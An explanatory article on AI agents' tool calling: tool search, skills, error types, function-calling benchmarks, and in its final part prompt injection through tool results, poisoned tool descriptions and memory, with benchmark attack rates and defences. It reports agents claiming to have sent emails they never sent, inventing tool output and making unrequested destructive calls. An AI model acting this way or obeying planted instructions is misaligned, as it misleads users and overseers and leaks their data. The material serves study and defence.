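*HumanMCP* (2026) measured this decline in three small models. As the list grew from 10 tools to 100, each model became about ten percentage points less likely to choose the right one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, dropped from 98.4% to 88.2%. When *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once instead of filtering them by application, the model used tools less often and less accurately. Shuffling the tool descriptions, which were normally in alphabetical order, also had a substantial effect, even though the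 order has no bearing on which tool is right.

These models are old or small, so the results are better evidence that long lists cause errors than of how many errors a current model would make.

### Searching for tools

A host can avoid long lists of tool definitions by giving the model a tool that finds other tools. Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* suggests switching to search when definitions fill more than a set share of the context window, for example 1% to 5%. In a window of 200,000 tokens, that is 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, far fewer than the 58 tools require.

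In Anthropic's version, the search works as follows:

1. The harness sends all the definitions but marks most of them for later loading. At first, Claude sees only the search tool and any tools that the developer has chosen to keep loaded.
2. Claude searches for a word such as "calendar".
3. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools, and return up to five matches by default.
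4. The full definitions of those tools enter the conversation, and Claude can call them.

The new definitions appear after the existing text, so the start of the context stays the same and the cache still works.

Anthropic reports that search reduced token use by 85% in its example. In its internal tests with large tool collections, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't state how many tools the tests included. The newer model gained less, which may mean that better models handle long tool lists more easily, but two models are weak evidence.

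If the search fails, the model never sees the tool it needs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents searched by keyword among 511 tools. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools in each task's reference solution and called 81% to 83%. If a task needs three tools and a model finds each with an independent probability of 87%, it finds all three only 66% of the time. (Some tasks may have other solutions with different tools, so a missing tool doesn't always mean failure.)

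Keyword search also fails when the user and the tool's author use different words. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a request about Slack in a company whose catalogue contained only Microsoft Teams. A keyword search found nothing, while a search that also compared meanings found `teams_send_message`. The paper counts this as a success, and it probably is for a company that uses only Teams, but sending a Teams message is the wrong action if the user wants to reach someone on Slack.

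*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a search by meaning over 121 tools, and the top match was correct 92.1% of the time. This figure measures the accuracy of the search, although the paper presents it as evidence that models call tools more accurately when they see fewer of them. A model that sees only the top match would not have the correct tool in the other 7.9% of cases.

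A developer could set the search to return more matches, but this brings back the long list. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that going from 10 candidates to 100 lowered models' accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points, even though the right answer was nearly always among the 100. It also warns that a high success rate can make a search look better than it is. If 4 of 58 tools suited a task, a program that picked 20 at random would include at least one of the four 83% of the time.

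Search gets harder as the catalogue grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compares methods by F1, a score that is high only if a search finds most of the needed tools and returns few others. When the catalogue grew from 4,000 tools to 8,000, F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.42 for ordinary retrieval and from 0.70 to 0.64 for a model trained with the Search-R1 method. All the methods did worse still with 16,000 tools. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) attributes a similar decline to near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamics calculators with slightly different assumptions, which can push the right tool out of the results.

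Search also takes time, and a model is unlikely to look for a tool without some indication that a useful one exists. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded and to list the available tool categories in the system prompt. If that list includes calendars, a model with no calendar tool in its context has a cue to search for one.

### Agent Skills

A tool definition explains how to call one function, but many tasks also require knowing which functions to use, in what order and under which conditions. A developer can put instructions for this in the system prompt, but they take up space there even when the user wants something else. In December 2025, Anthropic published Agent Skills, an open standard for instructions that a model loads when it needs them.

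A skill is a folder with a file named `SKILL.md`. One for the meeting example might look like this:

```
---
name: reschedule-meeting
description: Use when the user wants to move a meeting.
---
1. Read the events on both days before choosing a time.
2. Stay within every attendee's working hours.
3. Update the calendar. Email attendees only if that succeeds.
For meetings with customers, also read customers.md.
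```

At first, the model sees only the name and description. If the user asks to move a meeting, the model opens the rest of the file, and it reads `customers.md` only if a customer is involved. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this saves space and also leaves out long instructions for other jobs, which can distract the model from the current one.

Skills work alongside tools. The skill above gives the model a procedure, but the model still needs `update_event` to change the calendar. A skill can also name the MCP servers it requires, so that the host connects to them only when the model uses the skill.

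*SkillsBench*, a benchmark discussed in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), found that skills prepared by people improved agents' performance, but skills written by models did not. Skills probably help partly by giving agents accurate information about unfamiliar software. In *ClawsBench* (2026), agents without skill files made over a thousand errors by using commands that didn't exist.

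When skills are loaded on demand, the model still has to read a list of their descriptions, which grows as skills are added. At 100 tokens each, 500 descriptions take 50,000 tokens, nearly as many as Anthropic's 58 tools. *SkillBrowser* (2026) kept the tasks, the model and the required skill the same and varied only the number of descriptions shown. The more descriptions the agent saw, the less reliably it loaded the skill it needed.

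## How often do tool calls go wrong, and how?

A model can choose the right tool from a long list and still fail the task. In the meeting example, it has to read the calendar, move the budget review to three o'clock on Thursday, email Anya and tell the user what it did. An ordinary harness detects few of the errors the model can make in these steps.

| Error | Example | Can the harness detect it? |
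|---|---|---|
| Needless call | The model reads the same two days of the calendar twice | Only if it looks for repeats |
| Missing call | It moves the meeting but never emails Anya | No |
| Wrong tool | It calls `create_event`, so there are now two meetings | No |
| Invented tool | It calls `reschedule_meeting`, which doesn't exist | Yes |
| Wrong argument | It moves the meeting to Friday | Only if the value is invalid |
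| Wrong order | It emails Anya before the calendar accepts the change | Only with a rule for this case |
| Misread result | The calendar returns an error, and the model carries on as if the change had worked | No |
| False report | It tells the user that Anya knows, but it never called `send_email` | Only if it compares the answer with its log |

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found 464 calls to invented tools in logs of 4,388 conversations with six models, or about one for every nine or ten conversations. Those calls fail, but most other errors produce calls that run normally, so researchers can count these errors only if they know what the model should have done.

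### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe their benchmark as the de facto standard for testing function calls. A typical item has a request, one or more function definitions and a reference answer. In an example from UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, a user asks for the probability of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The function takes the number of trials, the number of successes and the probability of success, so the correct values are 20, 5 and 0.6. A model that assumes the die is fair and enters one sixth still makes a valid call but gets the wrong result.

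For most single-turn items, BFCL parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. The call that moves the meeting has this tree:

```
update_event
├── event_id: "ev_318"
└── start: "2026-10-08T15:00"
```

A program compares the function name and each argument value with the reference, which can list several acceptable values for one argument. Extra spaces and the order of named arguments don't matter. Because no function has to run, the method works for thousands of functions. It suits IDs and dates better than free text, since no list of acceptable values could cover every reasonable email to Anya.

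The single-turn items vary in how many functions the model sees and how many calls it should make. On "irrelevance" items, no function fits and the right response is to make no call. One such item in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* asks for the area of a triangle and offers only a function for body mass index. The question gives the triangle's height, and the function requires a height as input.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) finds that some models get almost perfect scores on BFCL's hallucination measure but struggle with even simple calls. This may be because a model that never calls a tool passes every irrelevance item, where the correct response is to make no call.

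The benchmark later added multi-turn conversations with simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Each of the 200 conversations has four variants: a basic one, one with a function missing, one with a necessary detail missing, and one with a much longer context.

Gorilla, the Berkeley project that runs the leaderboard, announced the fourth version in July 2025. It has three new parts:

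- Web search has 100 questions that need several searches. The model answers them once with snippets in the search results and once without.
- Memory has 155 questions, which the model answers with a key-value store, with vector search and with a running summary.
- Format sensitivity measures whether accuracy changes when the prompt asks for calls in a different format. It doesn't count towards the overall score.

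Search and memory together make up 40% of the overall score, and the conversations make up 30%. The two groups of ordinary single-turn items count for 10% each, and the irrelevance items count for the remaining 10%.

### From single calls to conversations

Patil and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but had trouble with memory and long tasks. IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, a small model from 2026, shows the same gap. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that it scores 87.0% on BFCL's original single-turn items and 76.5% on user-contributed items, but 33.6% on memory and 23.0% on conversations.

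Training can also improve one ability while weakening the other. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one version of fine-tuning lowered a small model's score on the original single-turn items by 57 percentage points but raised its score on the basic conversations by 9.5 points.

Larger models do better on conversations, but a small model trained specifically for function calling can beat them. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 49.1%, while Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and this specialised training, averaged 70.1%.

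Part of the explanation is how BFCL checks a conversation. After each turn, it checks that the simulated services are in the same state as the reference calls would leave them, and that the results the model received include those of the reference calls. It doesn't examine the calls themselves, so a model can delete a file, recreate it and still pass.

Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the logged calls with a stricter check. A conversation failed if the model repeated a change unnecessarily or made a destructive call that the reference didn't contain. They defined a call as destructive if it can't be undone or affects someone else. Examples include deleting a file, sending a message, booking a flight and pressing a car's brake pedal.

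| Model | BFCL score, conversations (%) | Score with the stricter check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 |

The stricter check puts Sonnet ahead. Two of the four annotators who decided which functions were destructive were Claude models, but that doesn't seem to explain the change. Llama-xLAM lost between 14.0 and 14.5 points on the basic conversations whichever annotator's definition the researchers used.

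Many of the unrequested calls came when a function was missing. Llama-xLAM made 48 of them in the basic conversations and 104 in the variant with a missing function. If `update_event` were missing from the meeting example, a model could delete the budget review and create a new one for Thursday. The calendar would look right, but Anya might get a cancellation notice.

Needless calls are harder to identify. Sonnet made 459 reads beyond the reference in the 200 basic conversations. Some may be sensible precautions, such as checking tomorrow's calendar before moving a meeting. Sonnet never repeated a read when nothing had changed since the last one, whereas Falcon3-3B, a small open model, did so 334 times.

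BFCL also penalises models for asking clarifying questions, because the user's messages are scripted in advance. A model that stops to ask which Anya the user means gets no answer and usually fails the turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a simple program that could reply, Haiku's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. They also marked functions as read-only or destructive, using annotations like those in the Model Context Protocol, but this made no measurable difference for any of the eight models they tested.

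### Customers, rules and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents as customer service staff for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer and answers the agent, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document with the company's rules, and tools that read and change a database.

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent should return the bottle, which saves $54.04, and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

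At the end, a program gives the attempt a score of

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

*r*<sub>action</sub> is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the two amounts. Each is 0 otherwise. This works whatever course the conversation takes, because the instructions and the policy together allow only one outcome. An agent that makes the return without Mei's confirmation breaks the shop's policy but can still score 1.

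The best model in the first tests, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures in the shop:

- In 55% of them, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it chose the wrong lamp for someone who wanted a less bright one with an AC adapter.
- In 25%, it made the wrong decision, often because it ignored a rule. One customer wanted to exchange two items, and the agent exchanged the first by itself, which used up the only exchange allowed.
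- In 19%, it completed only part of a request, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted all of them corrected.

To find out how much the agent relied on the policy, the researchers removed it from the prompt. In the shop, GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 points, so the model had mostly succeeded there through common sense. For the airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership and cabin class, its score fell by 22.4 points, to 10.8%.

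Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Steel.dev, a company that compiles benchmark results, lists a top score of 88.2% for the model Step-3.5-Flash. That score is directly comparable with GPT-4o's only if the tasks and the simulated customer are the same. A successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for a telecoms company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer can call tools there too, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a fix.

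### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide large differences in reliability. If eight customers ask for the same kind of return, the shop wants all eight to get the right one. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over tasks. (Pass@*k*, which Lin and Xu used to test models on mathematics, requires only one success.)

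Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Then

pass^8 = 0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.17

A second agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time at the rest. Its average is also 80%, but

pass^8 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.51

The second agent is more useful to a company that can find out which tasks it handles reliably and send the others to people.

In practice, researchers don't know the true chance of success. They run each task *n* times, count *c* successes, and estimate

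pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the share of all groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.62. Squaring 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average because chance variation in *c* inflates the square.

GPT-4o's average success rate on the shop tasks was 61.2%, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks fairly reliably and others very badly.

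Qwen3-8B was also inconsistent on BFCL. Kovalenko and Redchych ran it twice, once with the annotations that had no measurable effect and once without them. Its average score changed by only 0.6 points, but 147 of the 800 conversations had a different result.

Errors accumulate within a task as well. If a task needs 20 calls and each is right 98% of the time, all of them are right in

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 67%

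of attempts. To get through 20 calls 95% of the time, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.7% per call. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective accuracy per call is 99% and the success rate rises to 82%. Errors that cause others have the opposite effect, as when an agent reads the wrong customer's record and then uses it for the rest of the task.

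A similar calculation suggests that longer conversations bring new difficulties. BFCL's basic conversations average 5.7 reference calls. If Granite 4.1 3B made each call as accurately as it answers the original single-turn items, it would get about 45% of conversations right. It actually scores 23.0%, although that figure is an average that includes the three harder variants.

### Valid calls with wrong values

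In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o usually chose the right type of call but got an argument wrong. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this type of error alone in *Getting the Parameters Right*. In their audit of seven leading models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema, which constrained decoding could have prevented. The other 97.9% followed the schema but contained wrong values.

They identify three sources of difficulty, which also apply to a slightly more complicated calendar:

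- A value may belong deep inside a nested structure, such as the email address of the second attendee in a list of attendees.
- One argument may depend on another. A repeating meeting needs an end date, for example, and a single meeting doesn't. Often only the description mentions such a rule, so the schema can't enforce it.
- A value may come from an earlier result, as `ev_318` does, and the model has to copy it from the right event.

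The ParamBench benchmark has 1,022 calls to 81 real functions for managing cloud networks. The model is given the function to use and the results of earlier calls, so it only has to fill in the arguments. A fixed rule sorts the calls into five levels of difficulty by how deeply the argument values are nested, how many depend on others, and how many come from earlier results.

A call counts as correct only if every field matches the reference exactly, which is a strict standard for calls with many fields. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 63.7% with partial credit for each field, but filled in only 14.7% of the calls perfectly. Even after training on correct examples, it got almost none of the calls at the hardest level right.

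Stronger models also have trouble with arguments. On NESTFUL, another benchmark in which calls depend on earlier calls, Claude Opus 4.7 filled in only 33.4% of the arguments correctly. It saw no worked examples, so some of the errors may come from conventions it had no way of knowing.

### Can a confidence score catch a wrong call?

If a harness knew which calls were likely to be wrong, it could hold them for a person to check. Ye and colleagues tested several ways to estimate this. The simplest uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own call:

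score = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub> … *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the context and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the call. The score is higher when the call as a whole is less likely. Other methods have the model write ten versions of the call and measure how much they differ, which takes far more compute.

The researchers measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random wrong call a higher score than a random correct one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. On a mixture of single-turn BFCL tasks, the simple score averaged 0.76 and the best method that used ten versions reached 0.72, so the extra calls did not help. One likely reason is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it always assumes that a meeting lasts an hour, all ten versions will agree even when that is wrong.

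A score with an AUROC of 0.76 is not accurate enough to be the only basis for choosing which calls a person should check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 calls, 20 of them wrong, and the scores of correct and wrong calls follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 16 of the wrong calls would also flag about 430 correct ones.

Yu and colleagues got much better results with a probe, a simple linear classifier applied to the activations in one of the model's layers. It predicts whether a value will be right just before the model writes it. The probe's AUROC was 0.986 on data like its training data. But a score based on token probabilities reached 0.914 on the same data, so these errors were probably easier to detect than those in Ye and colleagues' test.

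The probe can also help choose between candidate calls. After extra training, Qwen3-14B got 35.8% of ParamBench's test calls exactly right, and 44.4% when the probe selected from several versions of each call. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which developers who use a commercial model over the internet don't normally have. It also needs a new probe for each model and type of task, because a probe's accuracy drops on others.

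### Claims about calls that never ran

A confidence score can't flag a call the model never makes. The model may leave out `send_email` and still tell the user that it has emailed Anya. Most training conversations with a request to send an email presumably end with the model confirming that it sent one, so the model is likely to write that confirmation even when it hasn't made the call.

Some models also invent a tool's output, as Cheng and colleagues' small model did when it had to work without Python. A user who saw only the final answer could not tell that no program had run.

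Models sometimes fail to act even after the user has told them to. In Kovalenko and Redchych's version of BFCL, the scripted user told Qwen3-8B to go ahead 38 times, and 15 times the model made no call. The researchers didn't record how often it claimed to have acted.

The main benchmarks detect a missing call but don't measure whether the model is honest about it. In *τ-bench*, an agent scores 0 if it tells Mei that it has returned her bottle when the database hasn't changed. An agent that admits the return failed also scores 0, although this is much better for Mei because she can try again.

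A harness can check for this more reliably than a user, because it keeps a record of every call it has run. It could show the user a list of completed actions beside the model's answer. The list would include the calendar change but no sent email. It wouldn't reveal that the model had misread a result and given the wrong new time for the meeting.

### How much of the score comes from the harness?

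A benchmark tests a model together with a harness, and the harness can make a large difference. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether a model can reproduce published research. On Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the entry *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model at 77.8% on this benchmark when it runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the same model at 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 33.3% with a general-purpose agent. The highest-scoring run was also the cheapest, at $87 compared with $169 and $127.

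Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, trace such differences to several parts of the harness. BFCL's standard prompt has about 200 words and only explains the output format. The prompt of smolagents, a general-purpose agent library, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a procedure for making plans. Parsers also differ in how they handle malformed calls. A strict parser records a call with a stray comma as a failure, while a more lenient one repairs the call and runs it.

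Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0% on every type of BFCL conversation in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests because the parser that BFCL assigns to it never detected a tool call in its output. The same model might have scored higher with a different parser.

Scores can also change when the harness stays the same. BFCL's web search tasks use live search results, which change between runs. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) found that BFCL category scores varied by up to 3.3 points (two tasks out of 60) between runs of the same model, solely because of how the servers processed the requests.

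Zhu and colleagues propose testing all models with the same prompts, memory, parser and environment, which would make it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. But a common harness isn't necessarily neutral. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on its own tools for editing files and running commands, so a harness with different tools could put Claude at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in Claude Code. A developer choosing a model for a product learns more by testing models in that product's own harness and repeating each task several times.

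## How can text returned by a tool mislead the model?

An attacker can also cause a wrong call by putting instructions in text that a tool returns. Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation whose description asks AI assistants to email the week's appointments to an outside address. The user never opens the invitation. When they ask the model to move the meeting with Anya, the model calls `read_calendar`, and the harness adds the stranger's text to the context with the rest of the result. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it writes a correctly formatted call to `send_email`, and an ordinary harness runs it.

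This is prompt injection, which OpenAI already warned developers about when it introduced function calling in 2023.

### Instructions and data in one text

A language model reads everything, including tool results, as one sequence of tokens, and any part can influence what it writes next. A program, by contrast, can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace prompt injection to the model's lack of a formal way to tell instructions from data. A chat template marks where a tool result begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. Training teaches the model to treat the text between them differently but does not guarantee that it will.

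A model can't ignore every instruction in a tool result. One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, so the model has to take the payee and the amount from that file. A user might also say "do what Anya asks in her email". The model has to work out which parts of the text the user wants it to act on.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker puts text where the model is likely to find it and doesn't need access to the model. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

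### How the text gets in

Tool results are the most obvious route for planted instructions to reach the model. Greshake and colleagues list web pages, social media posts, emails and code repositories as places to plant them. They found that the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page a user had open, was affected by text on the page even when the user couldn't see it. A short planted instruction can also lead the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. An email assistant is especially exposed because it reads and sends messages, so a planted instruction could make it send the same instruction to other people.

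Tool descriptions can also mislead the model, even if the attacker's tool never runs. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls this tool poisoning. The security company built an MCP server with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers, but the tool's description also contained instructions for the model. In one test, the coding agent Cursor read the user's private login key and passed it to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full argument.

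In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to this server and to a trusted one that could send email. The description of the adding tool contained a false rule about email, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user named another recipient. The attack works because the host puts the definitions from all servers into the same context.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, because clients periodically refetch the tool list. The US National Security Agency's assessment *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration with WhatsApp. A malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the client to expose messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

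A client can detect such changes by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the description, at the time of approval. Invariant Labs recommends this, but harmless updates also change the hash, so the user may have to approve them too. The check also fails if the server keeps its description but starts returning different results, because the hash stays the same.

The last route is memory. Greshake and colleagues point out that a model can copy an injection into its memory, where it remains after the conversation ends. For example, a web page might lead the model to save a false email address for Anya in `/memories/anya.txt`. The note remains after the page has left the context. A model that checks its notes before every task then reads the false address each time, and the address looks like something it learned from the user.

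### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The stranger in the first example can steal the user's appointments because the model can access private data, reads text that an outsider wrote, and can send information out. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails. For example, a model that reads only the user's own notes never receives the stranger's invitation.

The ways a model can leak data are easy to overlook. It can reveal an appointment in a search query, or in the address of a web page it requests, which whoever runs the site can read. The NSA describes a similar problem with GitHub's MCP server. Users granted blanket access to their code repositories, so malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. Such a leak has three ingredients, which are access to private data, text from an attacker and a way to send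 data out. A public repository can supply the last two, since strangers can write comments there and read what the agent publishes.

Some attacks need no way out. An instruction to delete tomorrow's meetings does its damage inside the calendar.

### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, from 2024, was an early test of such attacks on agents that make several calls. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives

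40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

test cases. A program checks the final state of the simulated services to determine whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge, because the injected text might mislead it as well.

GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when a generic injected message addressed both the model and the user by name. Leaving the names out made little difference, but a wrong name roughly halved the success rate. The attack succeeded in 92% of cases in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. It never achieved one goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. The agent often did only one of the two.

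More capable models were generally easier to attack, partly because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even when it tries. A low attack success rate can therefore result from either good defences or poor ability. Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairings.

### MCPTox

AgentDojo puts its injections in tool results, whereas *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts them in tool descriptions. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases. Each case adds a poisoned tool to a server's real ones and gives the model a harmless request. The attack succeeds if the model writes a call to one of the real tools that does what the attacker wants.

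| Type of attack | Example | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | The user sends an email, and another tool's description leads the model to change the recipient | 46.7 |
| Act when the user wants the poisoned tool | The user asks for the time, and the clock tool's description leads the model to read a private key | 36.7 |
| Act during a related task | The user creates a file, and the description of a "security check" leads the model to read a private key first | 26.7 |

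Wang and colleagues suggest that changed arguments are harder to detect because only one value in the call differs from the user's request. Across all three types of attack, the average attack success rate for 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 34.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the added text, not because it identified the text as suspicious.

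The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their results support this for reasoning, since turning it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four sizes of Qwen3. The results don't show a steady effect of model size. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

These percentages exclude invalid outputs, and they count calls that the models wrote, some of which a well-designed harness would have blocked. The models are also old. A comparison with InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of injected tool results, gave a more lasting result. When the researchers moved its attack texts into tool descriptions, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell to almost zero. An instruction in a tool result arrives just before the model acts, whereas one in a description has to specify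 when it applies. A model's score against one type of attack is therefore a poor guide to its safety against the other.

### How do recent models perform?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models from 2025 across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, attackers had to get the model to mark an urgent email about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

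Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness. Participants could see the conversation and knew which call they needed to produce, which made these attacks easier than most real ones, but the average also includes many attempts by beginners. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker does not need a new strategy for each target.

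A low attack success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Results from different tests in the table are not directly comparable.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7 / 33.6 / 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8 / 78.6 |
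| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average | 0.21 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others.

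The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that attacks usually succeeded when the same model controlled a screen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, compared with 3.77% of those in outside content.

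The newest models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. OpenAI said in December 2025, according to the article, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

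OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which reduces failures by a factor of 18. OpenAI trained Astra with an approach based on GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and the test also uses GPT-Red's attacks, so the score may not hold against attackers who use other methods. Even if it does, about 2,100 of every million such attacks would succeed.

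Comparisons between companies are harder because they publish different test results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave prompt injection results for tool use, coding, screen control and browsing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for attacks through connected services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

### Defences and what they cost

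Training a model to give tool output no authority adds no step to each call, and the newest results suggest that it works well. It reduces the chance of a harmful call but doesn't eliminate it. It can also make the model refuse to follow a document that the user wants it to follow. OpenAI says its training aims to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

A filter checks each tool result for injected instructions before the model reads it. AgentDojo's filter stopped the agent whenever it flagged something, and it flagged so much harmless text that GPT-4o completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of warnings that are false alarms. If one tool result in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless results, about 100 of every 101 warnings are false.

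Added safeguards can still help a great deal. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 controlled a screen. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards and 78.6% without them.

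Simpler defenses change only the prompt. The harness can put special markers around tool results and instruct the model to ignore commands between them, or it can repeat the user's request after every result. In AgentDojo, such defenses improved performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because they drew the model's attention to the original request. However, Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that repeating the request would stop an attacker who expected it.

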